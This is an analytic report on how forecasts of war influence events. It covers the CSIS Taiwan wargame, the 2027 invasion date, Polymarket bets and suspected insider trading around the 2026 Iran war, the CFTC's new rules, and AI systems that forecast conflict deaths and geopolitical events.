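CSIS set its wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026 and ran it 24 times. Most runs covered about three weeks of fighting. China always got troops ashore, but then had to supply them by sea while American, Japanese and Taiwanese missiles sank its ships. The designers thought China could land about 8,000 soldiers on the first day, compared with the 90,000 the Allies put ashore in Normandy in 1944. If the Chinese could not capture a working port or airfield before they lost their fleet, the invasion failed.

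The team first used the assumptions it considered most likely and then changed them. The losses are averages where there was more than one run.

| Scenario | Runs | Result | Combat aircraft lost | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely assumptions | 3 | Two clear Chinese defeats and a stalemate leaning against China | US 270, Japan 112, China 155 | US 17, Japan 26, China 138 |
| Assumptions that favour China | 18 or 19 | Three clear Chinese defeats, otherwise stalemates | US 484, Japan 161, China 327 | US 14, Japan 14, China 113 |
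| Assumptions that favour the defenders | 2 | Two quick Chinese defeats | US 200, Japan 90, China 18 | US 8, Japan 16, China 129 |
| Taiwan fights alone | 1 | China takes Taipei after ten weeks | China 240 | China 34, Taiwan its whole navy |
| Japan stays neutral and US bombers cannot take part effectively | 1 | Chinese victory | No full count | US 62, including four carriers |

The report's counts are slightly inconsistent, since the runs in these groups total more than 24. The share of runs that China lost is not the probability that it would lose a war, because the designers chose how often to play each scenario. They ran so many games with assumptions favouring China to test whether their first result would hold. If they had made Taiwan fight alone twenty times, China would probably have won most of the games, but the real odds would have been the same.

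The games are better evidence about what the result depends on. Cancian and colleagues conclude that China is unlikely to succeed if Taiwan resists, the United States joins the war within days, and American forces can fight from bases in Japan and have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. A Chinese planner can use the same list to decide where to apply pressure, for example by threatening Japan until it refuses to let American forces use the bases.

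### Counting the dead

In the runs with the most likely assumptions, China had about 7,000 casualties in ground combat, a third of them deaths, and lost another 15,000 soldiers at sea, half of them assumed dead. That makes roughly 10,000 dead. More than 30,000 Chinese survivors on the island would probably have become prisoners. Taiwan's army had about 3,500 casualties, a third of them deaths. When Taiwan fought alone, its army had 85,000 casualties and the Chinese ground forces had 70,000. None of these figures includes civilians.

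The American figure is much less clear. The summary says in one place that the United States and its allies lost "tens of thousands" of service members and in another that the United States and Japan lost "thousands". It also says that in three weeks the United States would suffer about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan. About 7,000 American service members died in those wars and more than 50,000 were wounded, so half would be about 3,500 if "casualties" means deaths and about 30,000 if it includes the wounded. Task & Purpose, a military news site, repeated the comparison and called it a "prediction".

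### How readers used the CSIS report

Other readers treated the game as a forecast. The University of Navarra's *Conflict in the Strait of Taiwan* describes the result as what "would most likely happen" if China invaded, and Hong Kong's South China Morning Post called it an "estimate". The CSIS team had written that its figures were not "precise predictions", but it had also called one set of assumptions the most likely and judged that China would probably fail. That judgment is a forecast, although it applies only if China invades.

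In Washington, people on both sides of the debate over defending Taiwan used the report to support their arguments. Responsible Statecraft's *War with China over Taiwan won't end well for anyone* (2023) presented the losses as a "dose of reality" for those who talked of fighting. The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan* concluded that the United States needed many more air-launched anti-ship missiles. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* reported that a panellist at the launch of the report asked whether the country was ready to accept the sinking of its carriers. In the 1930s, British pacifists and militarists had similarly used the same visions of a bombed London.

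The report could encourage or discourage an attack, depending on which finding Chinese leaders take more seriously. The prospect of failure should deter them. But Cancian and colleagues acknowledge that if China thinks Americans would not accept the projected losses, it might risk an invasion, as Saddam Hussein did in 1990. There is no public evidence that the study changed a military plan in Beijing or Taipei. Both governments have their own planners, and Taiwan's leaders already knew that their survival might depend on American help.

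A single study is also less convincing when compared with others. CIMSEC, a website on maritime security, published a review of twelve wargames about Taiwan. The defenders mostly did well in the games from before 2018, though with heavy losses. In the seven games between 2018 and February 2022, they won one, lost four and drew two. The two games after Russia's invasion of Ukraine again favoured the defenders. China's growing strength could explain the earlier decline, but its forces did not weaken in February 2022, so the designers had probably changed their view of how hard it is to invade a country that fights back. The CSIS report cites the mistaken forecasts about Ukraine and the Gulf War casualty forecasts as examples of overrating an attacker or an enemy.

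The 2023 games also left out decisions about nuclear escalation. *Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) reports on 15 later games that included them. The pressure to use nuclear weapons was greatest when the invasion was failing and the Chinese players feared that defeat would threaten Communist Party rule. However, players in the 2023 games thought escalation might be least likely in the runs that went best for Taiwan, because China lost quickly and had few troops ashore to rescue. The later games suggested that American diplomacy would do more than nuclear threats to keep China from using nuclear weapons.

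CSIS then studied a Chinese blockade in *Lights Out?*, released in July 2025. It had already acknowledged in its 2023 report that China might choose a blockade or economic pressure instead of an invasion. If published games persuade Chinese leaders that an invasion would fail, the games will have helped to prevent the war they forecast, but China may still use force in another way.

### How 2027 became an invasion date

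The best-known date for a war over Taiwan, 2027, comes from congressional testimony rather than a wargame. In March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who commanded American forces in the Indo-Pacific, told Congress that the threat to Taiwan was "manifest" in the next six years. This period, which became known as the "Davidson window", ends in the centenary year of the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces. Officials have since used 2027 to mean several different things.

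| Date | Source | What it said |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | Davidson | The threat to Taiwan is "manifest" in the next six years |
| 2021 | Milley | China is speeding up its ability to seize Taiwan, with 2027 as the target, but he does not expect an attack out of the blue |
| October 2021 | Taiwan's defence minister | China will be able to launch a full-scale invasion by 2025 |
| 2023 | Burns, the CIA director | President Xi Jinping has told the army to be ready by 2027 to invade successfully |
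| Late 2025 | Pentagon | China is preparing to be able to win a war over Taiwan by 2027 |
| March 2026 | US intelligence agencies | Chinese leaders do not currently plan to invade in 2027 and have no fixed timeline |

Most of these statements are about what China will be able to do. Burns also said in 2023 that the order did not mean Xi had decided to invade in 2027 or any other year, and China has never publicly confirmed that the order exists. But The National Interest wrote that the Davidson window "postulates a Chinese attack on Taiwan by 2027", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) describes a widespread reading of Burns's words that the March 2026 assessment contradicts.

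Treating "ready by 2027" as a prediction of war can greatly exaggerate the risk, because China's leaders would still have to decide to attack. Suppose, with invented numbers, that China has a 70 percent chance of being ready in 2027 and, if it is ready, a 10 percent chance of choosing to invade that year. If it would not invade unready, the chance of an invasion in 2027 is 0.7 × 0.1, or 7 percent.

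A budget request also helps explain why Davidson emphasised the next six years. His command was asking Congress for about $27 billion over that period to strengthen its forces. The warning could still have been sincere, since a commander who thinks an ally is in danger will naturally ask for more weapons.

### What the date changed

The 2027 benchmark has created urgency in successive American administrations for years, according to *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. The clearest case is the US Army in the Pacific. Its commander, General Ronald Clark, was Davidson's chief of staff in 2021 and helped prepare the testimony. *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026) reports that Clark said in October 2026 that his command was still working towards 2027. It has been rotating troops, equipment and supplies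 into the region. Clark called the year a deadline for being prepared, not a forecast of war.

The effect of the 2027 date on total spending is harder to estimate. China was adding ships, aircraft and missiles throughout these years, and Congress would probably have spent more on the Pacific even if Davidson had never mentioned six years. The date may have had more influence on which weapons were bought, because a deadline favours weapons that can arrive in time over ships that take a decade to build. Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, cited Chinese preparations for 2027 when he proposed about $40 billion of extra defence spending in November 2025. He also faced American demands to spend more, so the date was at most one of his reasons.

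In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) argues that the 2027 story distorts priorities and causes needless panic. Polling in Taiwan gives little sign of panic. In a September 2024 survey by Taiwan's government-funded Institute for National Defense and Security Research, 61 percent of respondents thought a Chinese attack was unlikely in the next five years, a period that included all of 2027. Most respondents evidently had not taken the American date as a prediction, or had heard it and disagreed.

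### Whether the date encourages anyone to act early

A publicly known deadline could tempt China to attack before it, as the forecast about Russia's army tempted some Germans in 1914. If Taiwan and the United States will be much better defended after 2027, Chinese leaders might think their best chance is before then. But China is growing stronger too. Altman (2026), in *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*, quotes Admiral Sam Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, as saying that China had added more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and 800 ballistic missiles in 18 months. As long as Chinese leaders expect their position to improve, the date gives them little reason to hurry.

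The United States and Taiwan have even less reason to strike first. China has nuclear weapons, and Cancian and colleagues advise Washington not to plan on striking the mainland even after an invasion has begun. Acting early would more likely mean sending extra forces to the region, which could increase American losses. In the CSIS games that used the most likely assumptions, the United States had placed two carriers near Okinawa to deter China, and lost both every time. Months of warning could also increase aircraft losses if the Air Force used the time to fill Japanese bases with aircraft, because about 90 percent of the aircraft the defenders lost were on the ground. But when the United States didn't mobilise until the invasion began, and entered the fighting late, China landed far more troops. A warning therefore helps most if the defenders use the time to spread out their aircraft and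 build shelters.

Political reactions to the date could be more dangerous than military ones. Lonnie Henley, a retired American intelligence officer whom the CSIS report quotes, thinks China will not attack while it believes unification without war is possible, but will attack if it decides force is the only option left. He thinks this judgement depends on politics in Taipei and Washington. If Taiwan and the United States form something close to an alliance because they expect a war, Chinese leaders may conclude that peaceful unification is no longer possible. The forecast would then be self-fulfilling, although closer ties would also make an invasion more likely to fail.

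### Where the 2027 claim stands

In their annual threat assessment of 18 March 2026, the American intelligence agencies said publicly that China had no current plan to invade Taiwan in 2027. They judged that China would prefer to gain control of the island without force (Army Times, *US assesses China not planning to invade Taiwan in 2027*, 2026). They also thought Chinese officials knew that an invasion would carry a high risk of failure, especially if the United States intervened (Yang, *The US is re-evaluating the threat of Chinese military action in Taiwan*).

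The Washington Times (2026) reported that some China experts thought the assessment was faulty. The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) noted that the assessment came out while President Trump was taking a softer tone towards China, and that the public version did not explain its reasoning. The assessment annoyed Beijing anyway, according to *China does not plan to invade Taiwan in 2027* (2026). In Taipei, the defence analyst Bryce Barros told TaiwanPlus' *China Has No Plans To Invade Taiwan in 2027* that he was not surprised, and that the emphasis on 2027 had confused what China's army could do with what its leaders wanted.

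The Straits Times reported that by October 2026 American officials thought an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely. They said Xi's anti-corruption campaign, which had left only two active members on the once seven-member commission that runs the armed forces, had delayed military preparations. They also thought Beijing wanted to see who would win Taiwan's 2028 election. Neither reason has much to do with Davidson's warning, so the absence of an invasion in 2027 would be weak evidence that the warning worked. American preparations may also have discouraged an invasion by making it look riskier, but the officials did not list them among the main reasons for the delay.

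Paparo said in December that he had always avoided treating 2027 as a "go by date", but that China was growing more confident. American officials say Xi has not withdrawn the goal of being able to take Taiwan by 2027, though few officials now expect an invasion that year.

A reassuring forecast can also change what governments do. Trump has said that Xi told him China would not invade while Trump is president, and since May Trump has held back about $14 billion of arms for Taiwan. He calls the weapons a "negotiating chip", so he might have delayed them even if he had expected an attack. But it is easier to bargain with the weapons if Taiwan doesn't seem to need them soon.

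The officials who played down 2027 also told Reuters that China might look more seriously at force in 2028 and beyond if Lai's party wins again, particularly if Lai is re-elected. Taiwanese voters can read this forecast before they vote. If it frightens enough of them into choosing a government that Beijing prefers, it could reduce the risk of war by helping China get what it wants without fighting.

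## Betting markets on the 2026 Iran war

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. On 21 February 2026, a week before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, a Polymarket contract that would pay $1 if the United States struck Iran by the end of the month cost 20 cents, in effect a forecast that a strike was 20 percent likely. Unlike forecasts from intelligence agencies or think tanks, Polymarket's forecasts change whenever someone trades, and traders who are right make money. Someone who secretly knows of an attack can therefore profit by trading, which moves the price and reveals part of the secret, and someone with power over events may be able to profit by changing them.

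### How a price becomes a probability

A "Yes" share in a contract on a strike pays $1 if the strike happens by the deadline and nothing if it doesn't. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that people commonly read a price of 60 cents as a 60 percent chance. They do so because anyone who thinks the event is more likely than that can expect to gain by buying, which pushes the price up. On 21 February, a share in a strike by the end of the month cost 20 cents. A trader who thought the chance was 50 percent would have valued each share at 50 cents, and could have bought 10,000 for $2,000 and received $10,000 when the strike came. The price is only a rough probability, because richer and bolder traders have more influence on it.

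Polymarket often lists the same question with many deadlines. *Whether Is Not When* (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026) reports that it listed 63 deadlines for a strike on Iran in 2026. Subtracting the price for one deadline from the price for a later one gives the implied chance of a first strike between the two.

| Deadline | Price on 21 February | Implied chance of a first strike in each period |
|---|---|---|
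| 28 February | $0.20 | 20% in the last week of February |
| 31 March | $0.63 | 43% in March |
| 31 December | $0.75 | 12% from April to December |
| No strike in 2026 | | 25% |

Traders expected a strike, but probably not that month. Somebody who saw only the first price would have thought they doubted there would be a strike at all.

### The Pentagon's market and the Saddam contracts

In 2003 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned a Policy Analysis Market, where traders would bet on political, economic and military events in the Middle East. Its designers hoped prices would combine knowledge scattered among many people. That July two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan, publicised the project and objected that it would let people profit from terrorism and assassination. The Pentagon cancelled it the next day, before trading began.

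A commercial betting exchange called TradeSports was already selling contracts on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by various dates. The economists Andrew Leigh, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz used the contract prices to measure the probability of war with Iraq. They found that when it rose by ten percentage points, oil rose by about $1 a barrel and American share prices fell by about 1.5 percent. The contracts probably had little effect on oil or share prices, since the same news would have moved all three. But the study showed that a betting market could track a risk that mattered to much larger investors.

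### What people bet on Iran

People bet more than $1 billion on military decisions and outcomes on Polymarket between January and mid-May 2026, according to CBS News' *Suspected insider accounts net $2.4 million on Polymarket Iran war bets* (2026). Trading in contracts on the date of an American strike on Iran totalled about $529 million, including roughly $90 million on the 28 February deadline (Whale Alert, *Six wallets net ~$1M on Polymarket Iran‑strike bets*, 2026). In April, bets on a ceasefire passed $170 million, Bloomberg's *Polymarket Iran Bets Draw Fresh Dispute and Insider Scrutiny* (2026) reported.

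Trading volume is larger than the amount people stood to lose, because it counts a share again each time somebody resells it. It also includes wash trades, which are fake trades in which accounts deal with one another and end up holding what they started with. Fan and colleagues attributed 13.8 percent of the shares traded in the markets they studied to wash trades.

Prices swung widely before the war. The contract for a strike by the end of January reached 78 cents on 14 January but paid nothing. The contract for a strike by 28 February traded near 60 cents on 30 January, at 20 cents on 21 February and at 7 cents on the day before the attack. *Why Did Polymarket Trading Surge an Hour Before the Iran War Started?* (Overton and Pan, 2026) describes a surge in trading about an hour before the strikes began.

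### The accounts suspected of inside knowledge

Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, report that six new accounts made about $1.2 million on the contract for 28 February, buying some shares for as little as 10 cents. One account, "Magamyman", made its first trade 71 minutes before news of the strike broke, when the price implied a 17 percent chance, and earned about $553,000. *伊朗战争相关预测市场异常交易累计4500万美元* (杨, 2026) relays a later Bloomberg analysis that counted different accounts. Bloomberg found eight that together made more than $520,000 within hours, and flagged $45 million of bets on the Iran war as abnormal.

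To look for a wider pattern, Mitts and Ofir screened more than 93,000 Polymarket contracts on all subjects from February 2024 to February 2026. They scored each account's trading in each contract on five signs, including unusually large bets, trades shortly before the event and high profits. The trades they flagged won 69.9 percent of the time, far more often than chance would predict, and made about $143 million in unexplained profit. Because the screen selected partly for profit, the high win rate is less surprising. Mitts and Ofir acknowledge that they can't see what any trader knew, and that a winning bet may have been one half of a strategy that lost money elsewhere.

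With 63 deadlines on offer and thousands of accounts betting, someone was likely to buy the right contract at the right time by luck. Fan and colleagues examined 338 sets of contracts on conflicts, looking at what new accounts, very large accounts and accounts with a record of good timing had bought in the previous 24 hours. Adding these purchases to current prices did not improve predictions of whether an event would happen within one or three days. A few accounts could still have traded on leaks without noticeably changing the average over so many contracts, and the Iran accounts may be among them.

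Prosecutors have stronger evidence in other cases. American authorities charged a soldier with using classified information to bet on the January 2026 capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Prediction Markets Need Informed Traders* (2026) puts the soldier's profit at more than $400,000. Israel indicted a civilian and a military reservist for allegedly using wartime secrets to place bets. By June, Polymarket said it had referred nearly 100 accounts to law enforcement and that its referrals had contributed to the first two American convictions for insider trading on a prediction market.

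### Whether the price could have warned Iran

Insiders who buy before a secret attack push up a price that the target can also see. In this case, the warning was weak and late. The 28 February contract rose from 7 cents the day before to 17 cents some 70 minutes before the news. Even that higher price implied an 83 percent chance of no strike by the deadline. There is no public evidence that Iran reacted to the price, and the attackers killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, within the first week.

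Insiders do better to buy late and divide their purchases among several accounts, because buying many shares early raises the price of the rest and attracts attention. This weakens the warning that the market gives. A government planning an attack could also try to mislead people by selling shares to keep the odds low. In *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026) simulated an election market in which one very rich trader held a biased view. The trader could shift the price temporarily, by an amount that depended on the trader's share of all the money in the market. The distortion lasted longer when other bettors copied the price.

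Prices gave little warning of other attacks either. Fan and colleagues dated 208 unscheduled geopolitical events by the first web report of each. A day before that report, the price was at least 50 cents for 56 percent of the events that people were then trading. For comparison, it was at least that high a day before all 51 scheduled central-bank decisions they examined. The median price a day ahead was 97 cents for talks, meetings and phone calls, but only 32 cents for military strikes, which attackers usually try to hide.

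Polymarket has advertised an accuracy of 90.4 percent one month before its contracts settle, counting a price as correct if it is on the right side of 50 cents. This is less impressive than it sounds, because someone who always bet on "No" would have been right on 74 percent of its settled Yes/No contracts. For warnings, the share of events that prices predicted is a more useful measure. Of the contracts still trading a week before the strike on Iran, 18 later paid out, and only eight of those were priced above 50 cents at the time.

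### Whether a strike will happen and when

To separate what traders know about whether an event will happen from what they know about its date, Fan and colleagues treat all the deadlines for a question as one forecast. On 21 February, the chance of a strike by 28 February was the chance of any strike in 2026 multiplied by the chance that it would come that soon if it came at all:

0.20 = 0.75 × 0.27.

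They score forecasts by the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. This is a proper scoring rule, and it turns the product of the probabilities into a sum. With base-2 logarithms and only the three deadlines in the table, the market scored −2.3 that day: −0.4 for whether the event would happen and −1.9 for when. A perfect score is zero, so most of the loss came from misjudging the date.

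The 28 February contract cost 20 cents. It would have cost about 3 cents if traders had known nothing about the date and had given every remaining day of the year the same chance, so the price contained some information about timing. But across 12,573 daily readings of such forecasts, only about one-eighth of the information in prices concerned the date, and nearly all of that appeared once traders already thought the event more likely than not. When prices on the day before an event implied a date at all, that date was a median of 18 days too late.

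Fan and colleagues conclude that a high price means an event is likely, but not necessarily imminent. Combining contracts for all the deadlines gives a better forecast of the coming week than looking at one contract. Even so, when the combined forecast caught half of the events due within seven days, only 26.5 percent of its warnings were right, so a government that mobilised after each warning would have done so needlessly about three times out of four.

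A false alarm such as the 78-cent price in mid-January could in principle have been a self-defeating forecast, but price data alone can't distinguish that from a mistake.

### Prices as focal points

A market price could also affect a crisis by giving governments and firms the same expectation of what will happen. Newspapers, intelligence analysts and researchers who test AI forecasters now use Polymarket prices. In January 2026 Dow Jones said it would show the prices in its publications, including the Wall Street Journal, and an article in a US Army intelligence bulletin proposed using them as early signs of security threats.

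Nechepurenko (2026), in *Price as Focal Point*, argues that a market price turns private beliefs into common knowledge, because everyone sees the price and knows that others see it too. A shipping company may privately suspect that war is coming and still send its tankers because its competitors are sending theirs. If all the companies see the odds of war reach 75 percent, they may all stay away. The idea matters most when any of several forecasts would come true if people acted on it, because a conspicuous price could help determine which one they settle on.

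According to the paper, a market price can affect the event it forecasts only if people can see it, understand it easily and trust it, and if it stays at its new level for a while. People must also be unsure what to do and care what others will do. The forecast is more likely to fulfil itself if officials and journalists respond to it and no rival source, such as an opinion poll, gives a different number. It is more likely to defeat itself if the side expected to win becomes complacent or the other side mobilises to prevent that result. Nechepurenko admits that nobody can know in advance which reaction will be stronger.

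To predict which price movements will influence people, the paper multiplies three quantities:

persistence × agreement × breadth.

Persistence is high if a price keeps moving in the same direction over half an hour, and low if it falls back. Agreement is high if nearly all traders are on one side, and breadth is high if no small group holds most of the money. During the 2024 American election, Donald Trump's price jumped by about 11 cents after his debate with Joe Biden and again after someone tried to assassinate him. The first jump had mostly disappeared four hours later, and it scores about 0.15. The second lasted and scores about 0.68, so according to the paper, it should have influenced donors and journalists more.

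Nechepurenko had no direct data on how concentrated the traders' positions were, so the paper assumes the same level for each event. A rich trader using many accounts could also make one person's opinion look widely shared. The scores don't measure influence, and the paper doesn't test them against what donors or journalists did. It says causation is unproven because the same people were also reading polls and news.

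The argument is even weaker for war, since the detailed evidence comes from an election. Governments can check a betting price against secret intelligence, and the surge in the last hour before the strike on Iran left almost no time for anyone to coordinate. The prices in January and early February lasted long enough to matter. They are more likely to have influenced airlines, shippers and insurers than governments, because these companies know less, but it would be hard to separate the effect of the prices from the effect of the news behind them.

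### Betting on something one can change

Most of the suspected insiders on Iran may have known about an attack, but nobody has shown that they caused it. A profit of $553,000 is a poor reason to start a war, and the leaders who make that decision have much more at stake. It is easier to change the date of an attack. The strike came on the last day covered by the 28 February contract, so a one-day delay would have made every Yes share worthless. An official who could delay an operation or announcement by a few hours could therefore decide who won some $90 million of bets.

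Contracts with deadlines reward this kind of power. In *ForesightFlow*, Nechepurenko (2026) reviewed the publicly documented cases of suspected insider trading on Polymarket and found that they were consistently bets on whether something would happen by a given date. In the contracts that Fan and colleagues studied, gains and losses from betting on dates came to $836 million, compared with $662 million from betting on whether events would happen at all.

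A bettor may also profit by changing the record of an event. French authorities are investigating whether someone used a hair dryer on an airport's temperature sensor to win bets on the weather. War contracts have a similar weakness because they often settle based on what particular sources report, so a bettor could profit by getting a report changed without influencing the war itself.

It can be uncertain how a bet will settle, as it was with the agreement that ended the Iran war. On 2 June 2026, Polymarket's odds of a permanent peace deal by 15 June were 14 percent. An account only two hours old started buying that day. On 14 June, Pakistan's prime minister announced a deal, and within six hours the odds rose from 12 percent to more than 80 percent. Bettors disputed for three days whether the announcement satisfied the contract before it settled as "Yes", and the new account made about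 $370,000.

When bettors dispute a result on Polymarket, the holders of a digital token vote on it. A contract's price therefore partly reflects how traders expect such a vote to go. *Price as Focal Point* warns that someone with enough tokens could influence the official result without affecting the event, and outsiders who read the price as a probability would not see this.

### The case for markets and the new rules

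Supporters argue that prediction markets give the public information it would otherwise lack. Mitts and Ofir, who want stricter rules, cite a Federal Reserve study in which prices on Kalshi, a competing exchange, predicted inflation and economic growth at least as well as professional forecasters did. A post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog argues that a useful market needs informed traders. Civilians in a threatened city might benefit from a price that rose before an attack, even if the trader who moved it acted out of greed.

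The argument that betting markets inform the public is weaker for secret military operations than for economic statistics. A trader can improve a forecast of inflation by studying public data, but the people who know the hour of an air strike usually have a duty to keep it secret. The price is most informative when one of them breaks that duty, which could endanger the pilots. Evidence from Polymarket suggests that the public benefits little, since prices seldom rise much until shortly before a strike.

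Exchanges also say that firms can use contracts to insure themselves against war. An airline that would lose money if fighting closed its routes could buy Yes shares and collect if that happened. But Bloomberg's *Iran Bets Expose Limits of Prediction Markets for Wall Street* (2026) found that small bettors dominated the largest contract before Khamenei's death. GZERO Media's *The Case Against Political Prediction Markets* accepts that markets can have these benefits in theory, but argues that political contracts systematically fail to meet the conditions for them.

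A 2010 US statute lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates derivatives exchanges, bar contracts on war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest. The text of the CFTC's 2011 rule banned such contracts outright on registered exchanges. People could still bet on Iran through Polymarket, which ran on a blockchain and let them trade anonymously, because it was in what Mitts and Ofir call a legal grey area.

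In June 2026 the CFTC proposed replacing the outright ban with a case-by-case test. It said that contracts involving war would be "highly likely" to fail the test, but that it would also consider whether a ban might push trading to less regulated markets overseas. The commission approved a final rule on 4 December (Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026)). The rule sets up a 90-day review and lets the agency block contracts it finds contrary to the public interest, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Establishes 90-Day Review Process for Certain Event Contracts* (2026). The rule takes effect 60 days after publication.

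In *Different Markets*, Macey (2026) proposes that exchanges and the CFTC refuse contracts on narrow outcomes that traders can control and contracts that strongly reward harmful acts or leaks. Under this proposal, people could still trade on information they obtained lawfully. A contract on the exact date of a strike would probably be refused on all these grounds.

Congress has focused on who may bet. The Senate has barred its members and staff from trading on prediction markets. A bill from Representative Ritchie Torres would bar federal elected officials, political appointees and congressional staff from trading on contracts they have inside information about. Mitts and Ofir doubt the bill would have stopped the suspicious trades on Maduro and Iran, because other laws already cover soldiers and intelligence officers, and some of the traders may have been foreigners. Several bipartisan bills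 against insider trading were still pending in June, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

A separate CFTC rule will make exchanges collect data on traders' identities. From 29 January 2027, it will move reporting of these contracts to the system used for futures (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*). Investigators could then check more easily whether a new account belongs to somebody with access to military plans. But insiders who want to stay hidden will still have a reason to use platforms outside the CFTC's reach.

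## Projections of war made by AI

Some AI systems are statistical models that estimate how many people armed conflicts will kill in the coming months. Others are large language models (LLMs), which learn from a lot of text and can give a probability for an event such as an American strike on Iran. Researchers also have LLMs play the leaders of hostile states in invented crises to see how far the models escalate. Readers can easily mistake these simulations for predictions of what governments will do.

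### Statistical forecasts of conflict deaths

The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which publishes monthly forecasts of conflict up to three years ahead. VIEWS uses machine learning to find patterns in data on past violence, economic and social conditions, climate, geography and political institutions. For 2026, PRIO (2025) forecast 28,300 battle deaths in Ukraine, 7,700 in Israel and the Palestinian territories and 4,300 in Sudan.

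The Ukrainian figure was less than half of the 59,600 deaths that researchers had already recorded there in 2025. This is partly because the forecast is an average over many possible futures, including some in which the war ends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a war has an even chance of ending at once and would otherwise kill 60,000 people in a year. The average is 30,000, which would be off by about 30,000 in either case. The forecasts can also change quickly, and the one for Sudan had more than doubled in a month.

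VIEWS correctly identified six of the ten deadliest countries in 2023 and seven in 2024. Repeating the previous year's list would also get many of them right, because long wars stay near the top. New wars are harder to predict. The ten countries with the highest forecasts for 2026 did not include Iran, which the United States and Israel attacked in February.

*The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* explains why a single-number forecast is of little use before a war. If a quiet district has a 5 percent chance of an outbreak of fighting that would kill 2,000 people, the most likely number of deaths is zero and the average is 100. An official given either number could not tell from it that there was a 5 percent chance of 2,000 deaths.

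The monitoring organisation ACLED publishes forecasts from a similar system, CAST, which predicts the number of violent events, such as battles and attacks on civilians. VIEWS predicts deaths, so readers can't compare the two directly. VIEWS also uses ACLED's records of violence as one of its inputs, so the two systems are not independent.

According to PRIO's *Annual Narrative Project Report* (2026), the British, German and Canadian governments use VIEWS for internal planning. More than 2,300 users downloaded VIEWS forecasts over 5,500 times from one United Nations data site in 2025. But governments rarely tell the VIEWS team what they do with the forecasts, because the subject is politically sensitive, so the team usually can't say whether a forecast changed a decision. An exception is the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), which is working with the team on a procedure that would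 feed the forecasts automatically into its decisions, so that money reaches threatened areas before a food crisis.

### When prevention looks like a false alarm

If a warning leads officials to prevent an outbreak of violence, the records show a warning followed by peace, just as they would if the warning had been wrong. A system trained on those records will learn to treat the warning signs as harmless.

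Suppose that 100 districts show the same warning signs, and that 60 of them would see serious violence if nobody acted. The system forecasts a risk of 60 percent. Officials send mediators to all 100 districts, which halves the number of outbreaks to 30. The forecast now looks twice as high as it should have been, and when the developers retrain the system on these results, it forecasts 30 percent for similar districts. If officials act only when the forecast is above 50 percent, they send no mediators the next time, and 60 districts see violence. After another round of retraining, the forecast returns to 60 percent. No forecast can be right under this rule, because any forecast above 50 percent leads officials to send mediators, who reduce the rate to 30 percent, while any other forecast leaves the rate at 60 percent.

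In practice the mistake would be harder to notice, because officials respond to some signs more than others, and the forecast may give the least weight to the sign they take most seriously. For example, if officials send mediators wherever militias gather outside a town, and the mediators usually succeed, the system will learn that these gatherings are not very dangerous.

Developers could reduce the problem by recording each preventive action and making the forecast conditional on it. But they would need to know what governments did, and the VIEWS team seldom hears even how governments use its forecasts. Developers would also have to allow for mediators going to the most dangerous places. If violence occurs in 30 percent of the districts with mediators and only 5 percent of those without, a naive system will estimate that mediators make violence more likely.

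Researchers could measure the effect of prevention if officials ignored randomly chosen warnings, but people could die as a result. An automatic procedure like the one FAO is developing could be a substitute. If money goes to every region whose forecast passes a certain level, researchers can compare regions just above that level with regions just below it, which faced almost the same risk but received no money. They would learn more about hunger than about fighting, because the procedure is meant to prevent food crises.

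Nobody has shown how much successful prevention distorts the VIEWS forecasts. The distortion is probably small for a war like the one in Ukraine, which no reader of a monthly forecast could have stopped. It could be larger in places where a few peacekeepers or a timely delivery of food can prevent violence from starting.

### How well language models forecast events

A language model can answer a question about war from its training data alone, but the best forecasting systems search for news first. A system from the company Cassi AI breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces a final probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes this method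 and reports how such systems performed on the institute's own test.

In July 2026 the systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. On questions taken from prediction platforms such as Polymarket, Cassi's system ranked above the median superforecaster. But the superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems were compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the result, but the institute acknowledges that its comparison grows less reliable with time.

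The forecasting platform Metaculus gives professional forecasters and AI systems the same questions in the same season. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the scores of a team of AI systems against a team of professionals. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

| Season | Score of the AI team |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
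| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

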